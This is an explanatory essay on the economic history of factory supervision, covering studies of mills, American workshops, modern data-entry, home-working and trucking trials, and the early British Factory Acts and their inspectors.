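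Langlois doubts that factories were mainly a way to get more effort from workers. He argues that outworkers in textiles often worked as hard as factory workers, and that close supervision may have been a way to teach people to use unfamiliar machines. This seems plausible for a worker's first months in a mill, but it doesn't explain well why Belfast owners were still locking out experienced piece workers in the 1890s, long after the machines had stopped being new.

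### Workers who could not leave

Clark's claim that workers hired their bosses depends on workers being free to dismiss them by leaving. Many were not entirely free to leave. Until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime under the law of master and servant. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) found that prosecutions increased when higher prices for textiles, iron and coal made labour in those industries more valuable.

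At those times, a worker was most likely to find a better offer elsewhere, and competition between employers should have protected her best. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, which suggests that the law had been holding wages down. Naidu and Yuchtman also argue that workers got steadier wages in return, because employers could rely on them to stay.

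Clark concludes that disciplined workers were in no sense exploited, because they entered the mill voluntarily and were paid more to make up for its unpleasantness. Given the prosecutions, "voluntarily" is too strong for anyone on a long contract, but the prosecutions do not explain why mills paid so much more than the hand trades. An owner who could hold all his workers through the courts would have had little need to offer a large premium, so many workers must have been able to stay away or leave.

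## Factory surveys and censuses in Britain, America and France

Clark inferred the effect of discipline from wage averages and a handful of trades. Other economists have used surveys and censuses that cover hundreds of firms or thousands of separate jobs, so their results depend less on whether one weaving shed or pottery was typical. The British study measures supervision directly, while the American and French studies measure only related features, such as workshop size, the use of powered machines and building layout.

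### Machines and overseers together

Geraghty (2007), in *The factory system in the British industrial revolution*, argues that machinery, process supervision and better quality control were complementary, meaning that adopting any one of them increased the gain from adopting the others. This differs from the assumption behind much of the dispute, that machinery and supervision each contributed separately to the factory's success.

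Suppose a manufacturer makes a profit of 100 shillings a week with hand tools and no overseer. The table shows his profit after each possible change, using invented figures.

| | Hand tools | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| **No overseer** | 100s | 95s |
| **Overseer** | 90s | 120s |

If an employer buys machines but lets people come and go, the machines stand idle too often to cover their cost. If he hires an overseer for people with hand tools, the extra output does not cover the overseer's wage. Either change alone loses money, but making both adds 20 shillings to his profit.

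There is no correct way to divide those 20 shillings between the machines and the overseer. An owner who bought the machines first would attribute a loss of 5 shillings to them and a gain of 25 to the overseer. An owner who hired the overseer first would attribute a loss of 10 to the overseer and a gain of 30 to the machines. If real mills worked like this, it makes little sense to ask whether the gain came from the machines or the overseers.

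Two changes can be complementary even if each is profitable on its own. Gott's factory for hand spinners and weavers was apparently profitable, but it still fits Geraghty's thesis if supervision would have been worth even more to Gott with powered machines.

If the thesis is right, firms should have tended to adopt all three practices or none. Geraghty built a dataset from archives and studies of individual firms, and found that his measures of the three were positively correlated across firms. The main weakness of this evidence is that the correlation could have other causes. For example, a rich or ambitious owner might have bought machines, hired overseers and inspected his cloth carefully even if none of these practices helped the others. The firms whose records survive were also probably larger and longer-lived than most.

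Geraghty also suggests why an owner might supervise people on piece rates. A piece rate rewards only quantity, so a weaver can earn more by running her loom too hard, not cleaning it and letting faults pass. An overseer can watch the output, the quality and the machine together. Langlois mentions a similar argument about the care of equipment, but also Lazonick's objection that driving people harder encourages them to sabotage the machines to slow the pace. Geraghty's explanation seems right for many of an overseer's duties. It explains the locked gates in Belfast less well, because a weaver who arrives five minutes late hasn't damaged the cloth or the loom.

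### American workshops without engines

If supervision or the division of labour raised output without machines, large hand workshops should have been more productive than small ones. Sokoloff (1984), in *Was the Transition from the Artisanal Shop to the Non-mechanized Factory Associated…*, tested this with census returns for 534 firms in 1820 and 782 in 1850, all in the north-eastern United States. He counted any firm with more than five employees as a factory.

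That is a very small factory by British standards. Mokyr (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the Factory System*, estimates that Britain had around 900 cotton-spinning factories by 1800, a third of which employed more than 50 people, and that the average Manchester mill had about 400 workers by the early 1830s. But American firms changed how they worked well before they reached that size. In shoemaking in 1850, women and girls made up 7% of the workforce in firms with up to five workers, 23% in firms with six to 15 and 40% in larger ones. Sokoloff thinks the larger firms had divided the work into simpler tasks and may also have preferred workers whose output responded more to discipline.

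For each firm he calculated total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. For 1820 the formula was

productivity = V / (K^0.3 × L^0.7)

where V is the value the firm added to its materials, K is its capital and L is its labour. Adjusted for industry and location, firms with more than five employees were over 20% more productive than smaller ones in both years. Growing beyond 15 employees brought little further gain, which is plausible for hand work, since there is a limit to how finely an owner can divide it.

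The result depends heavily on whether L includes the owner. The next table gives Sokoloff's productivity index before adjustment for industry and location, with the smallest firms set at 100.

| Employees | 1820, owner added | 1820, owner not added | 1850, owner added | 1850, owner not added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 5** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **6 to 15** | 130 | 107 | 127 | 106 |
| **More than 15** | 135 | 103 | 129 | 101 |

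Suppose a small shop with an owner and two employees adds 900 dollars of value in a year, while a factory with an owner and 14 employees adds 4,500. Both produce 300 dollars per person. If the census counts only employees, the shop appears to produce 450 dollars per worker and the factory 321, so Sokoloff would be right to add the owners. But if the census has already counted the owners, adding them again gives the shop four people and the factory 16. The shop then appears to produce 225 dollars per person and the factory 281, which makes the factory look 25% more productive when the two are equal.

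Sokoloff had some evidence that the 1820 census left owners out of its employee counts. Nearly 7% of the firms that reported a single employee had two owners. Firms with two employees added an average of 821 dollars of value if they had one owner and 1,096 dollars if they had two, though only six of these firms had two owners.

Sokoloff's correction looks wrong for the later censuses. Margo (2015), in *Economies of Scale in Nineteenth-Century American Manufacturing Revisited*, examined the returns from 1850 to 1880 and the instructions to the census takers, and concluded that the census takers generally did count an owner who ran his shop alone. He agrees that the census understated labour in small shops, but he attributes this to their owners, who tended to report the number of people at work on a typical day and so left out extra hands in busy periods. Correcting for this reduces small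 shops' measured productivity much less than Sokoloff's method does, and larger firms no longer show a robust productivity advantage.

The 1850 result is therefore weak evidence. The 1820 result is somewhat stronger, because that census usually recorded who owned each firm and Margo's tests deal with later censuses. But even in 1820, some of Sokoloff's firms probably had more than hand tools. He classed every industry except textiles and iron as non-mechanised, so his sample included flour and paper mills, many of which used water power.

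His evidence on where small shops survived does not depend on how he counted owners. In 1850, furniture makers with no more than five workers produced 74% of the industry's value added in rural counties and 11% in urban counties. In Massachusetts in 1832, hat shops of this size in towns with another hat maker produced only 0.5% of the value added in hat making. Small shops seem to have lasted mainly where poor transport and a thin population protected them from larger firms. This suggests that larger firms could undersell them, but it does not show that the larger firms used less labour and capital.

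Even if the productivity gap in 1820 was real, Sokoloff could not tell whether it came from dividing the work or from making people work harder. Longer days are a less likely explanation, because larger firms in the 1832 survey reported slightly shorter days, although the difference was barely significant. He left shoemaking out of the 1850 comparison because many of the firms appeared to put work out to people's homes, which he suspected partly because their workers produced so little. He wondered whether those workers produced little because they worked fewer hours or had no supervision, but firms identified partly by their low output cannot be used to test the effect of supervision.

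### Timing hand and machine work

In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how much labour was saved by machinery. His staff visited workshops and factories, searched old business records and broke the making of each product down into separate operations. A factory that made garden rakes, for example, used six men and 16 operations. Cutting the iron for a dozen rakes took 2 minutes 24 seconds, and inspecting the rakes and overseeing the factory took 24 minutes. Wright published almost 1,600 pages of such detail in 1899, but admitted he had no means of adding it up.

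*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) finally did so. It matched 4,405 operations that existed in both the hand and the machine version of the same product. The machine version took 17.2% as much labour time on average, so an hour of work produced nearly six times as much. The study measured labour time for a fixed quantity of goods, so the gain could not have come just from longer working hours. That possibility was the main problem with Clark's weekly figures.

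Only 55% of the matched operations in the machine version used steam or water power. Atack and colleagues estimated what power contributed by comparing powered and unpowered operations within the same product. Power cut the time for an operation by about 65%, on top of the saving also found in unpowered operations. Averaged over all the operations, power accounts for 32.5% of the gap between hand and machine labour.

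That percentage is calculated using logarithms, which turn multiplied gains into sums. Power multiplied output per hour by about 1.8 and everything else multiplied it by about 3.3, which together give the nearly sixfold gain.

The estimate for power may be too high, because owners were likely to mechanise the operations where they expected to save most. To reduce this bias, the researchers gave an expert in the history of technology a list of words such as "cutting", "sewing" and "overseeing", without the times for each operation. The expert judged which of these activities could have been mechanised by 1900. Using these judgements to predict where factories would use power lowered power's estimated share of the gap to 23.5%, although the two estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

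A broader analysis of 3,876 operations also considered differences between the firms.

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| **Powered machinery** | 34.6% |
| **Division of labour** | 16.3% |
| **Age of the hand-work records** | 9.5% |
| **Shorter working day** | 2.6% |
| **High-volume production** | 2.4% |
| **Quality of the hand-made goods** | 0.5% |
| **Industry differences and unmeasured factors** | 34.1% |

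Atack and colleagues do not claim that the factors other than power caused the shares listed beside them. Division of labour, for example, tended to come with large markets and new factories, so its share may include their effects.

On these figures, power was probably the most important single factor, which supports Landes's claim about machines, but it explains well under half of the gain. The rest can't simply be attributed to supervision, because the study never measured supervision as a cause. Some of it may have come from better hand tools or hand-powered machines. If a powered machine also set the pace for unpowered jobs nearby, the calculation would credit that gain to other factors. Because it gives each factor a separate share, the calculation can't account for complementarity, or how much the factors depended on one another.

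The sixfold gain also exaggerates what factories saved on a finished product. Machine production added 3,275 operations with no equivalent in hand work, such as supplying power, inspecting goods and overseeing workers, and dropped only 329 hand operations. The comparison leaves out both groups, so it misses much of the labour needed to run a factory.

Wright's staff looked for the most modern factories they could find rather than a representative sample. For three quarters of the products, they had to use hand-work records from before the 1890s. They mostly compared factories with craft workshops, not with cottage workers under a putting-out merchant. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about what made American factories of the 1890s productive than about why the first British factories appeared.

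### Good and bad cotton mills in France

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) collects surveys of individual French plants from around 1800 and the 1840s, closer to the beginning of the factory system. It compares mechanised cotton spinning, which had only recently moved out of people's homes, with metalworking and papermaking, which had used large plants for centuries. All three industries adopted new technology from Britain in this period, but only the cotton spinners also had to learn how to organise a factory.

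French mill owners could buy machines from several domestic builders, and people across the country knew about the technology. Learning how to arrange the machines in a building was much harder. A mill had to be wide enough for one spinner to work two mules placed back to back, strong enough to withstand their vibration and bright enough for people to see the threads. The owner also had to get power to every floor and keep cotton moving from one process to the next. Of 148 early mill owners in another historian's sample, 62.5% were traders, bankers or commercial employees, so few were likely to have run anything similar before.

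In 1806 some cotton mills were far more productive than others. By 1840 average productivity in cotton had risen by 82%, compared with 68% in metalworking and 33% in papermaking. In metalworking and papermaking, good and bad plants alike became more productive. In cotton, the worst mills rarely improved, and most of the growth came from their closing and more productive new mills opening.

Suppose three mills produce 40, 100 and 130 units per worker, for an average of 90. If the worst one closes and a new mill producing 110 replaces it, the average rises 26%, to 113, even though neither of the other mills has improved.

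The early spread in productivity suggests that many owners had the right machines but organised their mills badly. If productivity had depended only on machines, mills with similar machines should have performed similarly. Juhász and colleagues explain the large number of very unproductive mills by assuming that the tasks of running a mill were complementary, so that a mistake in one reduced the value of doing the others well. If the effects of four tasks multiply, an owner who does each task 80% as well as possible gets only 41% of the maximum output (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

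The newer mills were more productive in 1806, even after the researchers allowed for their newer equipment. If the early differences had arisen because some spinners had not yet learned to use the machines, the older mills should have had an advantage from experience. Changes in the buildings suggest that owners were learning about layout. Early mills varied almost at random in their number of floors and in how square they were, while later designs were much more similar. A bad layout is hard to correct once the walls are up, which would explain why poor mills closed instead of improving.

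Early cotton mills also tended to be more productive if they were near highly productive ones, but this pattern was gone by the 1840s and never appeared in metalworking or papermaking. Skilled builders and engineers often moved between neighbouring mills, so knowledge probably spread locally before it became common. In Toulouse, several English engineers who had come to build one spinning mill later worked for other local owners, and some set up their own mills.

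The main weakness is that cotton differed from the other two industries in more than its need to reorganise. For instance, the Napoleonic blockade of British trade affected French cotton spinners differently across regions. The results hold when the researchers compare mills within the same region and allow for nearby battles, plant size and yarn quality. But with only two comparison industries and two dates, they cannot rule out every other cause.

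The French evidence fits poorly with Landes's account because good machines were not enough to make a good mill. It also fits poorly with Marglin's, because owners who had brought their workers under one roof still often ran mills that could not survive. These owners lacked several kinds of knowledge, including how to manage workers, but the clearest evidence is about the shape of the building. The study shows that factory organisation mattered, but not how much of its value came from supervising workers.

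### Large markets and fixed costs

None of these surveys explains why owners started building factories when they did. Langlois thinks the main trigger was the growth of large and predictable markets. A craftsman who makes a few different items each week has to decide how to make each one. If he can expect to sell thousands of identical items, somebody can make many of those decisions once and build them into a tool.

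His example is a jig, a guide that holds a drill in the right place so that an unskilled worker can drill plate after plate without a mechanic having to work out where each hole goes. A jig that costs 100 shillings and saves a shilling on every plate pays for itself after 100 plates, so it is worth buying for a workshop that makes 5,000 plates but not for one that makes 50.

Langlois calls the gain from longer-lasting and more capable equipment the volume effect. It differs from Adam Smith's division of labour, in which people specialise but may keep the same simple tools. The self-acting mule, which spread after the 1830s, reduced the skill a spinner needed because the machine did more of the work, although nobody had divided the job into smaller parts. Such equipment raised fixed costs, which made it more expensive to let people work as they pleased. The survival of small American workshops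 in rural counties fits the first part of this argument, that larger firms needed larger markets.

Lower unit costs do not include some of what workers gave up. Mokyr cites testimony from the early 1830s about workers who lived an hour's walk from the mill, a journey home workers did not have to make. Parents could also no longer look after children while they worked. A cottage worker could choose almost any combination of income and free time, whereas most mills offered full hours or nothing. Someone who would have preferred a little more money for a little more work could be worse off in a mill, even at a higher wage.

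High fixed costs also do not fully explain the need for an overseer. Clark argues that discipline is profitable when each worker uses a lot of fixed capital, which explains why an owner would want more effort. But Langlois points out that the right piece rate could normally get that effort without an overseer. The volume argument therefore needs another reason for process supervision, such as workers' weak self-control (Clark) or custom and distrust (Lazonick).

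Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz offered a different reason in 1972, based on jobs where nobody can tell who produced what. Suppose five people carry heavy beams together and share the proceeds equally. If one of them slacks and the team earns 10 shillings less, he loses only 2 shillings, and the others may not know whom to blame. All five could gain by hiring someone to watch them. To give him a reason to watch well, they let him keep whatever remains after he has paid them.

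This account of team production works for the beams, but Langlois thinks it fits textiles poorly. Merchants had paid for cloth and yarn by the piece for generations, and moving a weaver into a shed did not make her cloth harder to measure. Juhász and colleagues argue that continuous production made piece rates unworkable in cotton mills, because the line set the pace and everyone on it produced the output jointly. That seems too strong, because piecework was common in British cotton mills. Team production may better describe the jobs that mills paid by time.

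Langlois gives another reason why piece rates might have worked less well in a mill, even where the owner could measure everyone's output. Weavers in one shed could agree to hold back their work so that the owner would not cut the rate, which would have been hard for weavers scattered across several villages. An owner who only counted the cloth might never find out how much more they could have made.

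## Lorries, call centres and data-entry offices: supervision tested again

Mill records cannot show what the same weavers would have produced without an overseer. Modern employers sometimes change where their staff work, or how closely they watch them, while the task stays much the same. Economists have run some of these changes as randomised trials. The jobs are very different from weaving, but the trials make it much easier to isolate the effect of each change.

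### Workers who chose a penalty

Clark conjectured that mill workers accepted fines because they could not otherwise make themselves work as hard as they wanted to. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, looked for this problem among data-entry workers at an office in Mysore, India. The workers typed information from scanned images and earned 0.03 rupees for each accurate field, plus a small daily fee for turning up.

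On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. Those who reached it earned the usual piece rate, while those who fell short earned half that rate on everything they had typed that day. With a target of 5,000 fields, a worker who typed 4,800 would earn 72 rupees in piece pay instead of 144. A worker who typed 5,300 would earn 159 rupees with or without the target. Since a target could lower pay but never raise it, someone who always worked as hard as they had planned would have no reason to set one.

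Workers who were present set a target 36% of the time when they had the option. About a sixth never did, and a quarter did so at least 60% of the time. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, because they had tried both contracts in training and scored 93% on average in a quiz about them. They also set cautious targets, which they missed only 2.6% of the time.

Being offered the option raised average output by 2%, which implies a gain of about 6% when workers used it. Getting the same 6% through higher pay would have required raising the piece rate by about 18%, judging by a separate test in which a one-third increase in the rate raised output by 11%.

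The firm paid everyone weekly, and Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned each worker a payday of Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday. Workers produced 8% more at the end of the pay week than at the beginning. The weekend cannot explain this, because people had different paydays. The pattern looks like a mild version of the outworkers' week, in which they idled on Monday and worked late into Friday night.

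Workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were also 49% more likely to choose the penalty. This is probably the best evidence that self-control explains both results. Enjoyment of reaching targets might lead people to set them, but would not explain why the same people worked harder as payday approached.

One prediction failed. People who want to bind their future selves should be keener to set a target the evening before than in the morning, when the work is about to start, but the workers were equally keen at both times. Slow networks and unreliable buses may have made it risky to commit in the evening. The data support this explanation, although the researchers looked for it only after the prediction failed.

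Clark had no direct evidence that any piece worker wanted to be penalised. This experiment provides some, but it supports a weaker claim than his because workers turned the penalty down most of the time. In a survey at the end, 70% agreed that rules against absence would help them come to work more often, but 24% disagreed, and a mill imposed its rules on both groups.

In related theoretical work, Kaur and colleagues suggest why steady workers might have had to accept those rules. An employer cannot tell in advance who will put work off. A mill without discipline would attract procrastinators as well as steady weavers, and its owner would have to pay everyone less or impose rules. This may help explain why relaxed mills did not survive by employing only steady workers, although a high enough rent for the loom should also have kept the procrastinators away.

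The effect on workers also depends on who sets the target. On some days the researchers set it. Their two higher targets raised output by about 4% and 6% but did not significantly raise earnings, because workers missed them more than a tenth of the time and lost half their piece pay when they did. When workers could set their own target the evening before, their earnings rose by about 3% on average. An employer who imposes such a penalty can therefore get extra work for little or no extra pay, even if the same penalty helps workers who choose it.

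These gains are much smaller than the extra third that Clark attributes to discipline. A cautious target in an office constrains workers far less than a locked gate, so the experiment does not set an upper limit on what the mills could have gained. But it gives no reason to think weak self-control accounts for most of Clark's figure.

### Home or office by lottery

The data-entry workers in Mysore all worked in an office. If being in an office helps people keep working, sending them home should reduce their output. Managers at Ctrip, China's largest travel agency, worried about this in 2010, when rising rents in Shanghai made home working attractive.

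*Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of home working at Ctrip. About half of the 994 employees in two booking departments volunteered, and 249 of them qualified. Those with even-numbered birthdays worked at home four days out of five for nine months, while the other qualified volunteers stayed in the office. James Liang was Ctrip's co-founder and its chairman at the time, so the researchers had unusual access, but he also had a stake in the firm.

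Among employees who took customers' calls, the home workers answered 13% more calls a week. This was mostly because they spent about 9% more time on the phone during the same shifts, as they started on time, took shorter breaks and had fewer sick days. They also handled slightly more calls per minute, which they put down to the quiet. The quality of their work did not fall. Losing the lottery had not demoralised the office group, since its performance matched that of similar staff at another Ctrip call centre.

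Atkin, Schoar and Shinde got the opposite result in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (2023). They set up their own data-entry business in Chennai, India, hired 235 people for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to work at home or in the office, regardless of their preference. Home workers typed 18% fewer correct entries per minute, and the gap was 30% on the harder tasks. About two thirds of the overall gap was there on the first day, and the rest appeared because office workers learned faster.

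| | Ctrip, Shanghai | Data entry, Chennai |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers** | Volunteers with at least six months at the firm | New recruits |
| **Home** | Private room required | No private room required |
| **Hours** | Same fixed shifts as the office team | 35 a week, at times the worker chose |
| **Monitoring at home** | Logged calls, checks on recordings, a team leader | Logged typing, webcam pictures every 15 minutes |
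| **Pay** | Nearly half depended on performance | Mostly fixed, with a bonus for extra tasks |
| **Speed at home** | About 3% more calls per minute | 18% fewer correct entries per minute |

Ctrip's 13% is a difference in calls per week, and most of it came from extra time on the phone. The Chennai software stopped everybody at 35 hours, so the 18% is purely a difference in speed. Ctrip's home workers were only slightly faster than its office workers, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

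Atkin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the remaining difference. Ctrip's home workers had volunteered to work from home. They had spent at least six months in its offices, where they may have picked up good working habits. They also had a room of their own, whereas many homes in Indian cities are crowded and noisy, so the office in Chennai may have been quieter.

Volunteering looks like the weakest of these explanations. In Chennai, people who had asked to work at home were 27% slower there than in the office, while those who had asked for the office were 13% slower at home. Those who wanted to work at home were also faster typists when they applied, so they had more speed to lose. Atkin and colleagues find this pattern especially among people with children or other duties at home, who may have wanted to work there because of the same duties that interrupted them.

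Ctrip's employees chose better once they had tried both arrangements. When the trial ended, about half of the home workers returned to the office, particularly those who had performed badly at home. Only about 35% of the volunteers who had stayed in the office chose to move home. Most of those who changed their minds blamed loneliness. After these moves, the performance advantage of home working rose to 22%.

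The way Ctrip organised the work may matter too. Its system sent the next call to a worker's headset automatically, so a machine helped to set the pace, much as a water frame did. In Chennai, home workers decided when to start and how fast to type. But slacking explains little of the gap there. Home workers were idle for only about 2.5 percentage points more of their time, and their typing speed was lower but about the same at almost every hour of the day.

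Both employers watched their home workers, so neither trial measures the value of monitoring. Atkin and colleagues deliberately kept supervision as similar as they could at home and in the office. The trials do show that moving people into a shared building can change their output even if the employer watches them no more closely. Historical comparisons of factory workers with outworkers include any such effects of the building, so they are probably weaker evidence about the effect of overseers than they appear.

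### Cheap labour at home

Home working can also be worthwhile even when it makes people slower. In the early rounds in Chennai, 50 recruits who wanted to work at home were assigned to the office, and 40 of them quit as soon as they heard. The researchers had to add a bonus of about a week's earnings for people who completed the first week.

Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered short-term data-entry jobs to women in 1,670 households in West Bengal. Only 15% accepted an office job, while 48% accepted a job they could do at home while looking after children. Interruptions made the home workers less productive. But even if each did a fifth less than an office worker, an employer who offered home jobs to 100 women would get the output of about 38 office workers, compared with 15 if the employer offered them office jobs.

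Merchants who put out wool had a similar advantage. Many of their spinners could not easily have left home for a full day in a mill, and a merchant could tolerate slow or irregular work if it was cheap enough. This is a reason not to treat the survival of cottage industry as proof that cottagers were as productive as mill hands.

Ctrip saved about $2,000 a year for each home worker, roughly two thirds of it on office space. The home workers' pay rose by about 10% through larger bonuses, and they left the firm at half the rate of the office group. However, they were promoted about half as often as office workers who performed equally well, so being out of sight may have hurt their chances of promotion even though the firm logged their calls.

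### Moving people or moving information

Mokyr explains where people work by comparing the cost of moving people with the cost of moving information. Once workers had walked to the mill each morning, one overseer could show dozens of them how to fix a fault and check whether they had understood. To teach them in their cottages, the mill owner would have had to send somebody from door to door.

Transport and communication have both become much cheaper since then, so we can't predict where people will work from either change alone. It depends on which cost fell further and how much a firm still gains from having people together. If an expensive machine needs someone beside it, its operator will stay in the building however cheap telephone calls become.

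Mokyr also distinguishes the firm from the plant. A putting-out merchant could run a large firm with hardly any premises, as long as he paid by the piece, because nobody could check how long a cottager had worked. Ctrip, by contrast, recorded how many minutes each home worker spent on the phone, so it could monitor time as well as output.

By the 1990s, cheap communication had led some people to predict that work would return to the home. Mokyr quotes the writer Frances Cairncross, who suggested in 1997 that daily commuting might seem extraordinary in half a century. He did not make such a forecast himself, and warned that it might be too early to announce the end of the factory.

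His caution was justified for at least a decade. In the United States, the share of employees working mainly from home rose from 0.75% in 1980 to only 2.4% in 2010. Even within an industry, firms did not all respond to the technology in the same way. Bloom and colleagues report that JetBlue's call-centre staff all worked from home, while American Airlines allowed none to and United had a mixture.

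In 2020 the pandemic forced many employers to send people home, whether or not the work suited it. Atkin and colleagues cite later studies of IT professionals and call-centre operators that found productivity losses similar in size to those in Chennai. Splitting the week between home and office seems to work better. A later trial of this arrangement at Ctrip reduced the number of people leaving and slightly raised output. These results fit Mokyr's argument but not the boldest forecasts. Cheap communication has made home working practical for many jobs, but firms still seem to gain from bringing people together for part of the week.

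### Who owns the lorry

Long-distance lorry drivers are a useful case because they could not be gathered in one workplace. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied what happened when computers first let American haulage firms observe how their drivers drove.

Before that, a firm knew little more than whether the lorry had arrived on time. A driver could speed, take a long break and still be punctual, but speeding wore the lorry out faster. One remedy was for drivers to own their lorries, so that they paid for the damage. But by the custom of the trade, an owner-driver could refuse a return load that the firm's dispatcher had found for him. The firm therefore had to choose between careless driving by employees and haggling with owner-drivers over return loads.

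Suppose careless driving costs $60 a trip when the firm owns the lorry, and haggling costs $40 a trip when the driver owns it. Driver ownership is then cheaper. But if a computer costing $5 a trip cuts the cost of careless driving to $10, firm ownership costs $15 a trip and becomes the cheaper arrangement.

The simplest computers, which cost about $500 in 1992, recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use for the firm to read when the driver returned. More elaborate systems cost $3,000 to $4,000 and also sent the lorry's location to the dispatcher during the trip. Hardly any lorries had either kind in 1987.

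| Usual distance from base | Owner-driven, 1987 | Owner-driven, 1992 | Company-driven lorries with computers, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 50 miles** | 8.4% | 4.5% | 7% |
| **50 to 200 miles** | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13% to 21% |
| **Over 200 miles** | 21.1% | 13.9% | 27% to 35% |
| **All distances** | 14.6% | 10.1% | |

The overall figures fit the theory, but the computers cannot explain the whole decline in driver ownership. It also fell by almost half among lorries that stayed within 50 miles of base, few of which had computers.

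To deal with this, Baker and Hubbard divided the trade into narrow segments, such as refrigerated food carried long distances from California. Driver ownership fell with the adoption of computers, particularly on long hauls, where drivers had the most opportunity to speed and then rest. Lorries with computers also used less fuel per mile, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owner-drivers, as we would expect if owners had already been driving carefully for their own sake.

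Firms grew larger as a result and used fewer independent drivers. The lorry computers, the call logs in Shanghai and the webcams in Chennai began to fill the empty corner of Langlois's grid, process supervision of dispersed workers. Employers can now sometimes supervise people without bringing them together, at least when a machine can record the work. Such records help less with teaching the job. In Chennai, the home workers learned more slowly even though the software logged everything they typed.

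Supervision on the road made it less worthwhile for drivers to work for themselves. In Coventry, power in the home had the opposite effect on independence, because it let weavers work without an overseer.

Baker and Hubbard's analysis does not show whether the drivers were worse off. They assume that firms and drivers choose whichever arrangement produces the larger total gain, so they cannot test Marglin's suspicion that owners choose whatever gives them the larger share. The better fuel economy suggests that some of the gain was real, but it does not show how the firms and drivers divided it or how much the drivers minded the recorder.

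Better information didn't always favour the same kind of firm, either. In a companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) asked whether businesses used their own lorries or hired a haulier to move goods. Computer features that improved drivers' incentives shifted work towards businesses' own fleets. Features that helped dispatchers use lorries better shifted it towards hauliers, who could find loads from many customers.

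## The Factory Acts: inspecting the employer

Factories made it easier for employers to supervise workers and for the state to supervise employers. Parliament first set rules for mills in 1802 but left local magistrates to enforce them, which worked badly. In 1833 it created four paid inspectors for textile mills. Their successors gradually came to inspect nearly all of British manufacturing, reaching people who worked at home last.

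### Magistrates as inspectors

The cotton manufacturer Sir Robert Peel, father of the later prime minister, promoted the Act of 1802. Hutchins and Harrison explain in *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911) that he believed his own factories were badly mismanaged and said he had no time to put them right himself. The Act limited parish apprentices to 12 hours' work a day. Magistrates were to appoint two visitors to check the mills, and could fine offenders between £2 and £5.

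Some visitors took the job seriously. One complained that 16 apprentices were sharing a bedroom fit for eight, although he apparently hadn't measured the room. But the system faded, according to Innes in *Origins of the Factory Acts*. A House of Lords committee heard in 1819 that many counties had appointed visitors at first, but that appointments had then declined and visitors rarely reported. The Act also required owners to register their mills, but they increasingly failed to do so, and Peel was one of the few who still did.

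By then many mills had moved to towns and hired children who lived with their parents, and the 1802 limit on hours did not cover these children. An Act of 1819 banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under 16 to 12 hours a day. The manufacturer Robert Owen, who had campaigned for it, wanted paid and qualified inspectors, but Parliament again relied on magistrates.

Magistrates needed people to report offences, so the law offered informers half the fine, which eventually came to between £5 and £10. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so the informer had to be a worker. A parliamentary committee heard in 1832 that nobody who informed on a master could find another job in the district. Workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet, since in 70 Lancashire mills, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of the people under 18.

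### Four men and 4,000 mills

The 1833 Act covered powered textile mills. It banned children under nine, except in silk mills, and phased in a limit of nine hours a day and 48 a week for most children under 13, who also had to attend school. Nobody under 18 could normally work at night or for more than 12 hours a day.

Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833* reproduces the text of the Act, which let inspectors enter any mill at any hour while it was running and question people under oath. They could also write binding regulations, then try offenders themselves and fine them, usually between £1 and £20. Some AI companies now admit outside assessors, but only by agreement, whereas the factory inspectors had a legal right of entry. The factory inspectors also answered to the government, unlike the earlier inspectors who looked for stolen yarn and answered to employers.

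One rule could work only in a factory. If a child under 13 spent more than nine hours a day inside the mill's outer walls, not counting time in places such as a schoolroom or open yard, the owner was liable without any proof that the child had been working. No government could have applied that rule to a weaver's cottage, because his children lived there.

According to UK Parliament, four inspectors were far too few for 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the Act. An inspector responsible for 1,000 mills would have needed more than three years to visit them all, even at a rate of one every working day.

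Assistants called superintendents did some of the work. The best-known inspector, the geologist Leonard Horner, had five of them by the end of 1836, according to *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020). But the 1833 Act did not let superintendents into rooms where manufacturing took place, so they could check a mill's registers but could not see the children working. One superintendent lost his job for taking money from mill owners, and another appeared to be pocketing fines. The inspectors earned £1,000 a year but at first had to pay their own travelling expenses, and they often dined and stayed with the owners they were inspecting.

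### Taking an owner to court

In 1837 Horner prosecuted Ashworth's of Bolton, a firm with a reputation for treating its workers well. He and Henry Ashworth belonged to the same statistical society, and Cawood thinks Horner wanted to show that not even his acquaintances were exempt. The charges included employing children without a surgeon's certificate of their age. The owners sat alongside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three others. The magistrates imposed the minimum fines, which totalled 60 shillings, plus 51 shillings in costs.

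Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 for illegally employing a child under 13, and produced a letter in which Ashworth admitted it. The magistrates agreed that the offence had taken place but found it neither wilful nor grossly negligent, and acquitted the firm. They fined the child's father 20 shillings instead.

Cawood argues that fines this low made it cheaper to keep breaking the law. In 1816 a witness had told Parliament that a young child might cost a spinner 1s 6d a week, and an older one at least 3 shillings. On those figures, 20 under-age children would save their employers 30 shillings a week, enough to cover Ashworth's fine and costs of 111 shillings in less than four weeks.

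An Act of 1831 had tried to prevent such friendly courts by barring mill owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from hearing factory cases. The 1833 Act repealed it without replacing the ban. In 1840 a parliamentary committee criticised the Lancashire magistrates and asked for a new ban.

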